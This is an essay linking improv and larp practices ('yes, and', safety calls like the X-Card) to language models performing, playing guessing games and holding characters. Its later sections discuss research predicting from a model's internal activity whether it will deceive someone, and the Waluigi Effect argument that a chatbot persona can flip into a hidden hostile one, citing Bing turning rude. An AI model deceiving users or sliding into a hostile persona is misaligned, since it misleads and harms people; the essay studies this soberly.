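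Treasure Trap, a larp group at Durham University, has different calls for different real-world problems that come up during play. Under its *System Calls*, anyone may call "Safety!", which pauses all play. A player whose glasses have come off calls "Glasses!", and play stops around them until they find them. For a real fire, the call is ["Time out fire!"](Treasure Trap).

 A bare shout of "Fire!" could easily be part of an adventure.

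Treasure Trap also has a call, "Bow Out!", for a player who finds that the role-play has crossed a boundary. The others must pause while that player leaves the situation, and they may not comment in character on the absence. Without that ban, a partner could explain that the missing knight had always been a coward, and the player's exit would become part of the story.

Other calls interrupt play to different degrees. Sanitären (2018), in *Larp Guidelines*, reserves "Game off" for a real injury or a high risk of one, and everyone who hears it must repeat it and stop. "Relax" calms a scene down without halting it, and a partner who mistakes the call for a character's dialogue may still calm down a little. Quieter signals matter because a player may hesitate to use a call that would spoil everyone else's game. In *Emotional & Psychological Safety*, the editors who introduced Koljonen thought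 that the Lookdown, one of her inventions, suited larps in Japan because it interferes with other players less than "cut" or "brake".

Each of these calls works because the players have agreed that it is never part of the story. A chatbot faces a similar difficulty in telling whether a user's "stop" is part of the story, because both arrive in the same stream of text.

### What the accepting rule takes for granted

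Accepting a partner's offers is good advice only if everyone involved knows that the scene is fiction, has agreed to play, and won't face its consequences in real life. The students in the amputation scene met all three conditions. Both knew the leg was healthy, both had come to the class to improvise, and no leg was actually amputated.

Johnstone's advice about content depends on the same conditions. At first he thought artists should answer for the effects of their work, and he made his students analyse the implications of *Red Riding Hood* and *Moby Dick*. This only made them more inhibited. He then decided, against his own political views, to ignore content, and told improvisers not to feel at all responsible for the material that came up. If a student produced something disturbing, he treated it as normal and linked it to an idea of his own or somebody else's, so that the student wouldn't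 feel peculiar.

This is sensible advice for a student who is afraid of what may come into his head, but it is less helpful to the partner who has to act in the resulting scene. A player may be blameless for thinking of a humiliation and still be responsible for repeatedly putting a colleague through it. Johnstone didn't extend the excuse to physical harm. A student was once hit on the arm in a class that a colleague was teaching with Johnstone's masks. Johnstone took the blame because he hadn't warned the colleague that one of the masks tended to make people violent.

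A scene can also affect players who know they are acting and have agreed to it. Johnstone describes a class of students he knew very well, who wore masks cut from magazine photographs. They went step by step through a scene about the rape of a child, each acting in a separate space without touching the others. Johnstone had the impression that everyone was weeping, and nobody could really speak or work. The class agreed to end there. He doesn't report that anyone had objected to the scene beforehand, and perhaps nobody could have known how it would affect them.

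### Women in Chicago improv

The condition that everyone has agreed to play is hard to check, because someone can agree to improvise without agreeing to every part a partner gives them. Amy Seham, a theatre scholar, met this problem as a director before she studied it. Jepsen (2000) reports that Seham started a troupe for late-night shows in New Haven, Connecticut, and that most of the women, as Seham recalls, "didn't last too long". Some of the men were aggressive and domineering, and when she objected, they accused her of trying to censor them.

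By 1994 Seham, then a doctoral student, was interviewing Chicago improvisers about race and gender. According to *Library Journal*'s summary, her 2001 book *Whose Improv is It Anyway?* argues that young, straight white men dominated Chicago improv in numbers and controlled its content and style, which made things harder for women and minorities. *Improv So White* (American Theatre, 2019) draws on the book to report that many women and people of colour in the early scene felt estranged from all the "white guys in ties".

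The accepting rule can add to this imbalance. Suppose a man opens a scene with "Honey, I'm home." The woman beside him becomes his wife or girlfriend before she has spoken. She can still steer the scene, perhaps by revealing that she sold the house that afternoon, but only in that role. One such scene is a small burden. But the rule applies to one offer at a time, so it gives her no grounds for objecting that she was also cast as a wife or girlfriend in the last four scenes.

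As director of the Second City Training Center, Anne Libera introduced what Jepsen calls the "honey rule". If a man opened a scene by addressing a woman as "honey", only another man could respond. The rule is neat because nobody has to reject the offer. The scene still has a honey, but a man has to play the part, so a player can't use the line to put a woman in her place. The woman also doesn't have to choose, in front of an audience, between playing the part and wrecking the scene.

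A defender of "yes, and" could answer that the men in Seham's troupe were breaking the rule. Jepsen makes much the same point, since Viola Spolin's games require actors to support one another and to follow when someone else leads. Teachers also warn against players who take over. Tokyo Comedy Store calls this "driving" or "steamrolling" and says it makes an improviser unpopular, though that is a mild penalty for a player whose friends make up most of the troupe. The defense is fair, but a rule of mutual support doesn't cover what the weaker player should do once the stronger one stops supporting her. If she keeps accepting, she is the only one still following the rule.

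These women were not trapped in the strongest sense, because they knew they were acting and could leave, as most of the women in the New Haven troupe did. But leaving the troupe to escape a role also meant giving up the stage. Others found or started companies where different people made the offers. Jepsen reports Seham's view that a third wave of groups in the late 1980s and the 1990s opened the stage to women and minorities. These groups included the all-women troupe Jane, the African American troupe Oui Be Negroes and Mick Napier's Annoyance Theatre.

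The evidence comes mostly from interviews and recollection, so it shows that many improvisers had this experience, but not how often women got such parts or whether they would have got fewer under a different rule. The complaint has persisted. In interviews for The Mary Sue's *How Do Funny Women "Do" Gender On Stage?*, a teacher called Anna said it was hard to find partners "who see me how I see myself", while other women praised men who were "doing it right". In 2022, Aca-Media's podcast *The Politics of Improv Comedy*, whose guests included Seham, was still discussing whether "yes, and" needed revising.

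### Agreeing on limits before the story starts

The honey rule settles one matter before the scene starts. Role-players have more general ways to do this. In Big Bad Con's guide, a "line" is a subject a player doesn't want in the game at all. A "veil" is a subject that can be part of the story but stays out of sight, as when a film fades to black. Players can discuss both before the game, when there is no scene to spoil and no partner waiting for a reply.

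Nobody can list everything in advance, so the guide also includes the X-Card. Any player may tap the card or hold it up during a game, and the group removes what has just happened from the story, "no questions asked". This is a deliberate block that all the players have agreed to. The promise not to ask questions matters too. The doctor in the stalled scene answered a refusal with "Why not?", which was useful to say to a character but would pressure a player who really wanted to stop.

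These tools still need somebody to use them. In a history of safety in Nordic and American larps, Mochocki (2020) finds that until around 2010 players generally accepted risk and bore much of the responsibility for their own safety. Safety words fitted this attitude because they relied on a player in distress to speak up. Some groups have gone further and treated signing up for a game as consent to a certain intensity. But a player in distress may be the person least able to interrupt, particularly if everyone else seems to be enjoying the scene.

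Johnstone's work with masks is an extreme example, because the performer may not be in a state to ask for anything. A student put on a half-mask, looked in a mirror and let the character that appeared take over, which Johnstone regarded as a form of trance. During a show at Expo 67, the masked actor Roddy Maude-Roxby began throwing chairs about, and Johnstone walked on to stop him. Maude-Roxby said, in character, "S' goin' to be all right," and waved him aside. He later remembered the chairs but not Johnstone coming on. In class, students could disobey anything Johnstone told them except "Take the Mask off". When a man in his fifties slowly raised a chair as if to smash it, Johnstone walked towards him and gently gave that order, then put an arm round him once he had lowered the chair. Johnstone found that coming close to masked performers usually brought them out of the trance. If anyone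 refused to stop, he advised teachers to stay calm so that refusing would achieve nothing. He also quotes the anthropologist Jane Belo on a Balinese ceremony in which a man possessed by a pig god scattered the crowd, until a group of men seized him, poured water over him and massaged him until he woke. Johnstone thought people exaggerated the dangers. He wrote that he had never known a mask class to cause an injury, although he had just mentioned a cut hand and a student who used her mask as an excuse to hit someone she disliked. But he worried that performers who relied on the teacher to stop them might hit harder than they intended if the teacher was looking the other way. He concluded that masks were safest when the teacher was out of the room, because the actors then had to control themselves.

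## Language models performing with human improvisers on stage

A language model can't walk off, sweep the stage or tap a colleague on the shoulder. A troupe that casts one has to decide which humans will do these things for it, and who will rescue the scene when the model produces a bad line. Improbotics, founded in 2018 by two improviser-researchers, has tried various ways of dividing these jobs over hundreds of performances.

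### Lines through an earpiece

*Designing and Evaluating Dialogue LLMs for Co-Creative Improvised Theatre* (Branch, Mirowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the troupe's run of 26 shows at the 2023 Edinburgh Festival Fringe. Twenty improvisers shared the parts, and more than 1,750 people came. In most scenes one actor, the "Cyborg", wore an earpiece and spoke lines generated by a language model. In other scenes a small robot spoke the lines.

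A microphone at the front of the stage picked up the dialogue, and software transcribed it and sent it simultaneously to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. Because the audio didn't capture gestures or identify the speakers, an operator typed in who was speaking and what was happening. The models generated possible replies continuously. A curator, usually another performer, read them on a tablet, chose one and sent it to the Cyborg. The curator didn't know which model had written each line, and according to the logs, a line from any of the three was about equally likely to be chosen.

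The humans also told the models what sort of character to play. By default, the models tended to give helpful information, so the operator had buttons for lines that were "more snarky" or "more punny". For a scene in couples' therapy, the instructions asked for an improviser with "irreverent wit" who gives comically bad advice. The sample the researchers print casts the model as the therapist at the start and as one of the patients at the end, an inconsistency that a human improviser would have had to justify.

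### Who accepted and who built

The show opened with "Speed Dating", in which the robot went on several dates. Branch and his co-authors point out that a human in this part would adapt to each date and gradually reveal likes and dislikes, until the audience could see who the right match was. The robot's lines never showed consistent tastes, but the game succeeded because the audience enjoyed the robot's answers to the humans' outlandish offers.

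Speed Dating shows that three models and a human together failed to build a character, but it doesn't show what one model would have done alone. The models supplied the robot's lines, and the human chose among them quickly while also listening to the laughter. In Coupling, twenty-one acquaintances had the same trouble building a character when each of them added one word to a text.

In "Wedding Speech", the Cyborg had to give a speech at a former lover's wedding, drawing on the previous scene and on secrets the audience suggested. This tested whether a model could combine separate offers into one story, though the study has no separate scores for the speeches. "Hero's Journey" required the longest memory, since the Cyborg had to get from a bad job to a dream job while four or five actors kept returning as obstacles or allies. Even in this game, the designers let the Cyborg be a fairly passive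 hero whom the others could guide.

In a scene built on the suggestion "ketchup soup", the Cyborg plays Paul's date, who is meeting his parents. It calls the soup warming and "perfect for a cozy night in", and later remarks that unusual dishes make a meal memorable. Both lines accept the soup but add almost nothing. A third line, "I can already tell where Paul gets his hospitality from", is better because it flatters the parents by making them hospitable and their son like them, and either parent could build on it.

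The performers' comments suggest the same, though there are only 21 sets of anonymous answers, and some may come from the same person. One wrote, "He makes it difficult to yes and." Another said they had to do more work than usual on plot, relationships and justifying, and a third compared the experience to playing a long scene with a five-year-old. But one found the system "like another performer" whose responses often improved the scene, and was impressed that it could out-rap the humans. Another gave much of the credit for some excellent lines to the actor who delivered them.

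One of the Cyborgs found the lines relevant but felt that the story needed one more piece of information before it could end, which the models never supplied. "Not being able to give it as an improviser I felt frustrated and helpless," this actor wrote. So the performer in the study who came closest to being trapped was a human, who knew where the scene should go but had to wait for somebody else's line. *The Theater Stage as Laboratory* (Mirowski, Branch and Mathewson, 2025) reports that the following year the troupe replaced the earpiece with augmented-reality glasses, so that the Cyborg could choose among the lines. This gave the actor back some control over the scene, but also meant reading and keeping eye contact at the same time.

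Audience members mostly hoped the machine would succeed. On scales from 0 to 100, they gave it an average of 33 for natural communication and 76 for seeming "ignorant of the scenes". Only 150 people, fewer than one in ten, answered the survey. The researchers were assessing their own show and claim no statistical significance for the results. They also found that the models' lines often suited the context reasonably well, and that curators didn't always pick the most suitable one. Transcription errors and delays in delivery caused further problems.

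Human performers had to do even more with earlier models. When Mirowski and Mathewson began performing with a robot in 2016, the comedy came from the actor's attempts to justify whatever it said. *Collaborative Storytelling with Human Actors and AI Narrators* concludes from work of this period that models could move a story forward when humans accepted and justified their lines. This alone does not make a model an improviser, since a collapsing chair moved Johnstone's woodworm scene forward in the same way. In *More than Human*, a 2019 production by Gunter Lösel, the cast did not try to justify the model's suggestions. They instead used them, in the spirit of Dadaism, to explore their own "inner machine".

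The narrator experiment gave the model a part in which inconsistency did less harm. While six actors played a 12-minute scene set in a Pizza Hut, an operator typed a running summary, and GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, suggested what might happen next. It generated 455 sentences, and the operator read a small selection aloud. The model's contributions included a burly man and his wife, who became the heroine's mentors. Some sentences reversed a character's feelings. One performer recalled playing a sad character whom the narrator then declared happy, and loved having to justify the change. Such a reversal might have looked like a mistake coming from a character, but the actors could treat it as a turn in the plot because it came from the narrator.

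The operator also kept typing "Sally" when the heroine was called Sandra, and the model continued from the error. After the narrator announced that Brian and Sally had left the pizzeria, the performers turned the mistake into a joke. A male actor stepped in to play Sally, and the cast soon dropped the character. All five performers who answered the survey thought the model moved the story forward, but three also slightly agreed that it mainly introduced absurd or random information.

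By 2023 the models were producing fewer absurd lines, and the troupe noticed that the sensible ones seemed to make scenes less funny. Some members thought the absurdity had made the scenes fun, while others expected a different kind of humour once people were no longer laughing at the machine. A reply that merely fits the scene, like the praise for the ketchup soup, gives the other actors nothing to rescue and little to build on.

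### Teaching a model to say "yes, and"

Cho and May tried to teach language models to respond with "yes, and" by giving them examples. For *Grounding Conversations with Improvised Dialogues*, they paid annotators to listen to *Spontaneanation*, an improv podcast, and write down every "yes, and" they heard. Each entry pairs one speaker's line with another speaker's reply that accepts it and adds to it. The annotators found 10,959 such pairs, about a quarter of the dialogue. In a random sample of film dialogue, the proportion was 11 per cent.

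The researchers then trained a program on these pairs to find likely candidates in a large collection of film dialogue. The annotators checked its choices, and the researchers used their verdicts in the next round of training. Four rounds added 15,476 pairs, bringing the core collection to 26,435. Cho and May named it SPOLIN, after Viola Spolin. USC Viterbi (2020), the news service of the researchers' engineering school, reports over 68,000 pairs, but that figure is for an extended version with more than 40,000 pairs from film and television subtitles. May's remark there that over five times as many pairs came from other sources as from improv is also true only of the extended version.

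Few of the replies contain a "yes". In a sample of 200, 15 per cent agreed openly and 78 per cent agreed by implication. For example, one speaker says to pull up a plate for a photograph, and the other replies that the coleslaw is giving off a lot of glare. The remaining 7 per cent were "yes-buts", which reject a suggestion but keep the situation. In one of these, a speaker says that everyone must chant to the king, and the other objects that the chant is too erotic.

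The annotators' instructions did not always distinguish accepting from agreeing. In one of their examples, a character says it is starting to rain and wants to leave, and another answers that it is only sprinkling and the place is worth the trouble. The guidelines label this a contradiction, although the rain and the place remain part of the scene and the characters now have something to argue about. Johnstone probably would not have objected to the reply. Two annotators who labelled the same 90 pairs nevertheless agreed fairly well, scoring 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

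To test how useful the collection was, Cho and May trained a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on ordinary dialogue, on "yes, and" pairs, or on both. Human judges ranked the models' replies to 100 podcast lines alongside the improvisers' own, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). The table gives the average ranks for each of the three collections of ordinary dialogue they tried.

| Ordinary dialogue used | Ordinary dialogue only | "Yes, and" pairs only | Both |
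|---|---|---|---|
| Persona-chat | 3.67 | 3.41 | 3.17 |
| Cornell film dialogue | 3.73 | 3.39 | 3.34 |
| DailyDialog | 3.37 | 3.32 | 3.31 |

Training on the pairs helped, though barely in the last row. The improvisers still did far better, averaging 1.92 in the Persona-chat comparison and 1.87 in the DailyDialog comparison. In one podcast line, a customer asks whether anybody is there and says he'd like a bagel. The model trained on DailyDialog replied, "I'm sorry, sir. I'm not in the mood." The one trained on "yes, and" pairs said it was there too and was trying to make sure it could get a bagel. The human improviser offered to help and added that the bagels were burned.

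The burned bagels would give a scene something to develop, but two lines can't show whether the players develop it. Nor can they show a player bringing back something from ten lines earlier, or a premise like the wooden leg, which took several replies to build. Every cautious answer from the man who is thinking of selling his dog would pass the test. Cho told USC Viterbi that he wanted to work next on callbacks (Johnstone's reincorporation) and on what else follows from an unusual fact. May thought that bots of the time, including their own, were poor at maintaining continuity in a conversation. The pairs also contain no instruction about when to stop.

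### Rehearsing with newer models

Some later work has moved from performance to practice. *ImprovMate* (Drago, Sechayk and colleagues, 2025) describes a training partner built on GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. An actor performs in front of a webcam, and the program analyses the speech and one video frame per second, then writes the next part of the story without a human operator or curator. In one session, the program gave an actor a map in the story, which she began to use. It then wrote that the map was upside down, so she acted lost, and finally it turned a squirrel she had trusted into an enemy.

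Here the model adds much of the plot and the human does much of the accepting, though the model also fills out vague details the actor introduces. It keeps a list of characters, places and objects, which one actor valued because she always forgot names. She also liked being free to act as she wished, since a satisfactory outcome was guaranteed. That must be pleasant for practice, but it removes the risk that a partner won't know what to do with an offer. Another actor at first doubted that anyone could improvise in front of a computer, but ended up enjoying it.

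Drago and colleagues go too far when they say the system "efficiently replaces traditional theater training". Only three experienced improvisers tried it, and the researchers didn't compare their progress with anyone else's. The actors also missed the feedback that teachers and colleagues give. In an earlier survey and interviews with 15 members of the same club, putting a machine on stage as an actor was one of the less popular ideas.

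Other projects give the model a different job. In *HAMLET*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that existing systems for generating drama often produce models that lack initiative. Their own system plans the story before the performance begins, whereas Johnstone's improviser, like a man walking backwards, does not plan ahead. *Actor's Note* (2026) has a model ask actors questions for journals they keep about their characters. When researchers and artists met in Singapore in January 2026 for a first workshop on AI in live performance, Somabotics' *Press, PR & Media* still called the subject underexplored. The Edinburgh results in particular come from models that developers have long since replaced, and a current reasoning model might well manage the wedding speech.

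### What improvisers think of their partner

In *Improv and AI*, Will Hines, the co-founder of an improv school, describes trying some scenes with a bot made for improv. He gives it more credit than the Edinburgh performers might lead readers to expect. It "clearly yes-anded me", he writes, and it was impressively good at noticing the unusual thing in a scene. He could imagine students practising with one at home. But he never felt he was talking to anyone, and he had to frame his ideas very carefully to be understood. He had found ChatGPT a "cloying thirsty yes-man" in ordinary conversation.

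Hines thinks such programs miss tone of voice and changes of context. In an exercise he describes, the players may speak only numbers, in order, so everything depends on how they say them. He also imagines a scene in which two players have a heartfelt conversation. Very late in the scene, a third player reveals that they have been on the floor of the stock market all along, which changes the meaning of every earlier line without making any of them false. Hines asks whether a program could handle that but doesn't report trying it, so this part of his criticism is a prediction. His main objection doesn't depend on the answer, because he considers interaction between two or more human beings central to improv. Improv Chronicle's *Improv vs AI* takes a similar view.

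On Your Feet, a consultancy that teaches improvisation to businesses, is more welcoming. Its *ai for ai* advises people to treat a chatbot's surprising answers as offers, and the consultancy wrote the piece with ChatGPT in this way. The writers "took its offers and yes-anded them with edits and many additions", so by their own account the humans did the accepting and most of the building. TechRadar's *I tried doing improv with ChatGPT, it did not make it funnier* describes the opposite problem. GPT-4o's voice mode asked a journalist for a scenario and then supplied one about two astronauts without waiting for an answer.

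In *On Improvisation and Open-Endedness*, Hu (2025) attributes part of the trouble to how scenes end. Hu interviewed six experienced improvisers in music and dance. A dancer told him that some of her best ideas came in the last minutes of a session, when the approaching end gave her urgency and freedom. Hu argues that present-day AI lacks this sense of time because it doesn't tire or die. An operator could tell a model that three minutes remain, but in the narrator experiment the operator chose when to break into a scene, and in ImprovMate the actor decides when to conclude the story.

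## Twenty questions: playing without a hidden answer

Performing with a model shows what it adds to a scene, but not whether its lines follow from something like a plan for the story or a settled idea of the character. This is easier to check in the parlour game twenty questions, where one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking up to twenty yes-or-no questions.

### An object nobody has chosen

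In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) imagine a person playing this game against a chatbot. The person asks it to think of an object without naming it, and the chatbot replies that it has, but nothing in the conversation records which object this is. The chatbot then answers each question consistently with its earlier answers. If it has said that the object is not alive, is smaller than a shoebox and belongs in a kitchen, then a corkscrew, an egg cup and a teaspoon all fit. When the person gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names one of them.

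Many chat programs have a button that discards the last reply and generates another. If the person presses it after the chatbot has named a corkscrew, the new reply may name an egg cup, which fits the earlier answers just as well. Shanahan and his co-authors argue that this could not happen if the chatbot had thought of an object at the start.

They think a chatbot's character works in the same way. The chatbot starts with many possible characters and narrows them down as the conversation continues, which makes it more like an improviser than an actor who has studied a scripted part in advance. They call the probability distribution over the remaining candidates a "superposition". They offer this as a useful way to describe what the model does, not as a claim that it contains a list of objects or characters.

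Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, makes the argument more precise with a game in which the model secretly chooses a number from 1 to 10. Suppose the software always takes the likeliest token until the user asks for the number, and draws at random only for the final answer. If the user sends the same messages each time, every game is identical up to that answer, and so is the model's state. If one game ends in 7 and another in 3, the difference must come from the final draw. But if every game ended in 7, this would not show that the model had chosen 7 earlier, because it may favour 7 only after processing the user's question.

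### Johnstone's party game

Johnstone also played a guessing game without a hidden answer. When an actress told him that she couldn't make up a story, he offered to think of one for her to guess, but he never thought of one. He planned to answer "Yes" if her question ended in a vowel, "No" if it ended in a consonant and "Maybe" if it ended in "y". Her questions produced a story about insects that take over the world, live in the buildings people used to occupy, and eat until they no longer fit inside. Johnstone broke his rule when too many "No" answers discouraged her, and by the end he was saying yes to everything. When he played this at parties, the joke was to wait until the guesser complained about the others' perverted minds, then explain that the guesser had invented the story.

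Johnstone's rule resembles ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot that Stafford describes at the start of his essay. ELIZA kept conversations going largely by turning the user's words into questions. Johnstone's rule was even cruder, because it depended only on the last letter. It couldn't keep the story consistent, so he told the actress that the story contained no animals and, five questions later, that it contained insects. She didn't object, but connected the insects to the buildings herself and brought the buildings back at the end. A language model can do some of the work of keeping the story consistent, because its answers depend on the whole conversation. But the guesser still influences what the object turns out to be. For example, it is less likely to be an egg cup if the guesser never asks about kitchens.

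In both games the players build the answer from what has already been said, as Johnstone's improviser builds a story by looking back at earlier events. Johnstone taught this skill by splitting it between two actors. One described unrelated things for thirty seconds: a man in a cave among pieces of bicycles, a woman sending smoke signals, children playing in a river and an aeroplane breaking the sound barrier. The other then had thirty seconds to connect them. In Johnstone's version, the boom made the children look up and see the smoke, and they ran home and found a flying machine made out of the bicycles. A listener might think the bicycles had been planned for this from the start.

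The comedian Keegan-Michael Key uses the same image differently in an interview that *Walking Backward* quotes. As he backs up, he notices a light and some chairs, and works out that he is on a set with an interviewer. Key's set existed before he noticed it, so the chatbot's egg cup is more like the flying machine, which did not exist until somebody needed it.

### Staying consistent

Stafford claims that a model is committed only to staying consistent. This would be wrong if the model contradicted itself, or if it favoured a particular answer before anyone asked for it.

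Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models with the number game. After a model had been told to think of a number from 1 to 10, they asked whether it was 1, or 2, and so on, each in a separate conversation, with 200 trials for every number. If a player has really chosen a number and answers truthfully, then

P(yes to "Is it 1?") + P(yes to "Is it 2?") + … + P(yes to "Is it 10?") = 1

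because exactly one of the ten questions deserves a yes. For eleven of the models the sum was below 0.05, so these models almost always denied that the number was any of the ten. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 came much closer, with a sum of 1.085. It said yes to 7 in 60.5 per cent of trials and to 6 in 20 per cent. But when the researchers narrowed the range to the numbers 1 to 3, the same version's sum rose to 2.18.

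A player with no number in mind could also reach a sum of 1 by saying yes to each question with a probability of one in ten, as a player who kept all ten numbers equally open would. The low sums therefore count against both the idea that these models choose a number and the idea that they keep all the numbers open in the right proportions. Huang and his co-authors suspect that the models say no because any single guess is probably wrong.

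However, a single "no" doesn't contradict anything, so these results don't refute Stafford. Longer games test his claim better. The researchers told GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini to choose an object secretly, then asked up to 250 questions, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. A game ended in failure when no object could fit all the answers. GPT-4o mini failed in all 200 games, after an average of 41 questions, and GPT-4o completed all 250 questions in only 13.5 per cent of games. GPT-4o mini failed most often between the twentieth and thirtieth questions, and GPT-4o between the thirtieth and fortieth. A person playing ordinary twenty questions would therefore often finish before the answers became inconsistent.

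Huang and his colleagues attribute the contradictions mainly to the lack of a stable hidden object. Their control experiment suggests this is only part of the explanation. They gave GPT-4o the correct rankings of the objects and reminded it of its object at every step, so it didn't need to remember a secret. It still contradicted itself in 145 of 200 games. At least for this model, much of the trouble seems to be the difficulty of making hundreds of comparisons reliably.

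### Hangman with and without notes

A reasoning model could solve the problem by writing the object in its notes. Shanahan and his co-authors had already suggested in a footnote that a chatbot might record its object in a hidden monologue or, in coded form, in the visible conversation. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) tested the hidden monologue in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*.

In hangman, one player chooses a word and the other guesses its letters. The researchers had four reasoning models choose the word. After four turns, they copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word, either the revealed one or another that fitted the clues. A model passed if it confirmed the revealed word, rejected all the others, and had not given the secret away earlier. When the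 researchers deleted the models' notes after each turn, the models passed in only 2 to 12 per cent of games. They failed some games by denying every word and others by confirming several.

Suppose a hangman board reads "_ a _ e", so that "cake" and "game" both fit, and the player guesses "m". If the word is "game", the model must fill in the third letter, but if it is "cake", the model must reply that there is no "m". The visible conversation is the same in both cases, so a model that sees only that conversation gives each reply the same probability whichever word is the secret, and cannot be reliably right for both. Baldelli and his co-authors prove more generally that a model cannot keep a secret both hidden and fixed if it sees only the public conversation.

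The proof assumes that either word could have been the secret. It would not apply to a model that always chose "jazz", because the model could return to "jazz" at every turn without storing anything. However, a player who had learned the answer in one game could easily win the next.

When the models kept all their notes, they passed in 82 to 98 per cent of games. With a short private memo, which they rewrote at each turn and which usually took fewer than 100 tokens, they passed in 76 to 100 per cent. Four existing memory systems, designed mainly to retrieve things from the conversation, passed in only 0 to 14 per cent, because the conversation did not contain the word. So a model can keep to a choice if it has somewhere to write it down, but Baldelli and his co-authors report that standard chat interfaces discard the notes between turns. They found the same failure in ChatGPT (GPT-5.1), Gemini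 (Gemini 3) and Claude (Sonnet 4.5).

Leaving a fact unsettled usually does no harm in an improvised scene. The doctor in the woodworm scene could discover late that the leg was wooden, because nobody was relying on that fact earlier. But the researchers also had models play a patient with a hidden illness, as a medical student might use them to practise diagnosis. Without notes in which to record the illness, the models passed in 2 to 26 per cent of games. A student could reach a diagnosis by sensible questioning, even though the same "patient" might have confirmed a different one. With notes, three models scored between 54 and 82 per cent. The fourth, Qwen3 32B, reached only 16 per cent, as it had a strong tendency to reveal the illness even when it had notes.

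### Signs of what comes next

A model that hasn't written down a secret answer may still lean towards one. GPT-4o, for example, prefers 7, but this doesn't show that it chose 7 when told to think of a number.

Researchers can also look for signs of a later choice in a model's internal activity. *The Point of No Return* (2026) reports an attempt to predict from unfinished reasoning whether a model would commit to deceiving someone. On its scale, 0.5 means guessing and 1 means that the predictor always ranks cases that lead to deception above cases that don't. In situations that were not in the training data, predictors using the models' internal activity scored 0.645 to 0.714, and those using attention patterns, which reflect how strongly the models draw on different parts of the earlier text, scored 0.641 to 0.729. Predictors based on word choice did not transfer to new situations.

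So the model's internal state contains some information about the outcome before the text is complete, but the signal is modest. It doesn't show that the model has settled on an ending and is writing towards it, since the state may only make one ending more likely than another. Even a tendency like that means Stafford's claim needs qualifying.

### A guide who might be a con man

The same reasoning applies to characters. Let k stand for a possible character. If a model behaves like a mixture of characters, the probability of its next line is

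p(next | context) = Σₖ p(k | context) × p(next | k, context)

The first factor on the right is the weight of character k, given everything said so far, and the second is the probability that this character would say the line. The model multiplies the two for each character and adds the results. Each new line then shifts weight toward the characters who were more likely to say it.

Suppose a chatbot is playing a man who offers to show a tourist round a cathedral. Based on the conversation so far, there is a 95 per cent chance that he is an honest guide and a 5 per cent chance that he is a con man. Out of 96 lines, the guide would say something suspicious once and the con man 20 times, so the con man is 20 times as likely to say a suspicious line. The guide is only 1.25 times as likely to say an honest-sounding one (95 in 96 against 76 in 96), because even a con man usually tells the truth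 about the age of the cathedral.

To update the odds, one multiplies them by these ratios. The con man starts at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.

| What the man says | Odds on the con man | Probability that he is a con man |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| "It's closed today, but my cousin has a key." | 20 to 19 | 51% |
| "He only takes cash." | 400 to 19 | 95% |
| 13 honest-sounding lines | 1.16 to 1 | 54% |
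| One more honest-sounding line | 0.93 to 1 | 48% |
| Another 13 honest-sounding lines | about 1 to 20 | 5% |

Two suspicious lines are enough to make the con man the likely character, but it takes 14 honest-sounding lines to bring his probability back below 50 per cent, and 27 to return it to about where it started. When his probability is 95 per cent, the model itself would write 14 honest-sounding lines in a row only about once in 13 attempts. In the other attempts, it would write another suspicious line first, which would raise his probability again.

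### Is the change one-way?

Cleo Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, argues that such changes are one-way. Nardo names a well-behaved character and its opposite after Nintendo's Luigi and his mischievous counterpart, Waluigi. In one example, the opening dialogue presents a chatbot called Bob as hating croissants. Someone who read this dialogue at the start of a novel might suspect that Bob secretly loved croissants but lived under a tyranny that controlled what people ate for breakfast. Nardo argues that rules often appear in texts where somebody breaks them, and that once a text has described a character in detail, it takes little more to describe his opposite. The model therefore gives some weight to both a sincere Bob and one who is pretending.

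If Bob praises croissants, he can't be the sincere Bob, but however often he insults them, he could still be the pretender, who insults them too. Nardo concluded that in a long enough conversation the pretender would take over for good. As evidence, Nardo cited conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned rude and did not become polite again. But people had collected these conversations as examples of bad behaviour, so those examples don't show how often the chatbot behaved well throughout.

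The cathedral example supports part of Nardo's argument, because the con man's probability rises much faster than it falls. It does not support the claim that he must eventually take over. An early reply to the post explains why with a simpler case. Suppose Luigi always says A, Waluigi says A or B with equal probability, and each starts with a probability of 50 per cent. Every A doubles the odds on Luigi, so a B becomes less likely. However long the conversation lasts, the chance that a B ever appears cannot exceed 50 per cent.

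The same holds for the con man, as long as the lines come from the mixture itself. At the start, the next line is suspicious with a probability of about 2 per cent, and this would raise him to 51.3 per cent. Otherwise he falls to 4.04 per cent. His average probability after the line is

0.0203 × 51.3% + 0.9797 × 4.04% ≈ 5%

which is where he began. This holds after every line, so his expected probability never drifts, although individual conversations can move a long way. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates the principle with somebody who almost believes in a universal law. A counterexample could destroy the belief at any moment, and this small risk of a large fall has to be balanced by small rises whenever no counterexample appears.

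The principle also limits how often the con man can take over. Suppose we stop each conversation when his probability first reaches 95 per cent. If this happened in more than one conversation in 19, his average probability would exceed 5 per cent, which the principle rules out. So in at least 18 conversations out of 19, his probability never reaches 95 per cent unless something outside the mixture raises it.

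Other replies defended Nardo by pointing out that models have limited memory. If the model in the simpler case can see only the last ten lines, and all of them are A, the odds against Waluigi can't rise above 1,024 to 1. Each further line then has about one chance in 2,050 of being B. If Waluigi says only B once he has revealed himself, the model will get stuck with him sooner or later. How soon depends heavily on how much the model can see. With 100 lines in view, the odds against Waluigi would reach about 10³⁰ to 1, and no conversation would last long enough. Forgetting can also help the good character. If the con man goes back to talking like a guide, his two suspicious lines eventually drop out of view.

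Nardo accepted that the change was not inevitable, and added that a model could get stuck elsewhere, such as repeating the same word forever. Nardo still argued that a good character becomes more probable slowly and reversibly, while a bad one can jump to 100 per cent in a single token and stay there. The jump is plausible, but it is permanent only if the good character could never say the revealing line. In the cathedral example, the guide says something suspicious once in 96 lines, so his probability never falls to zero.

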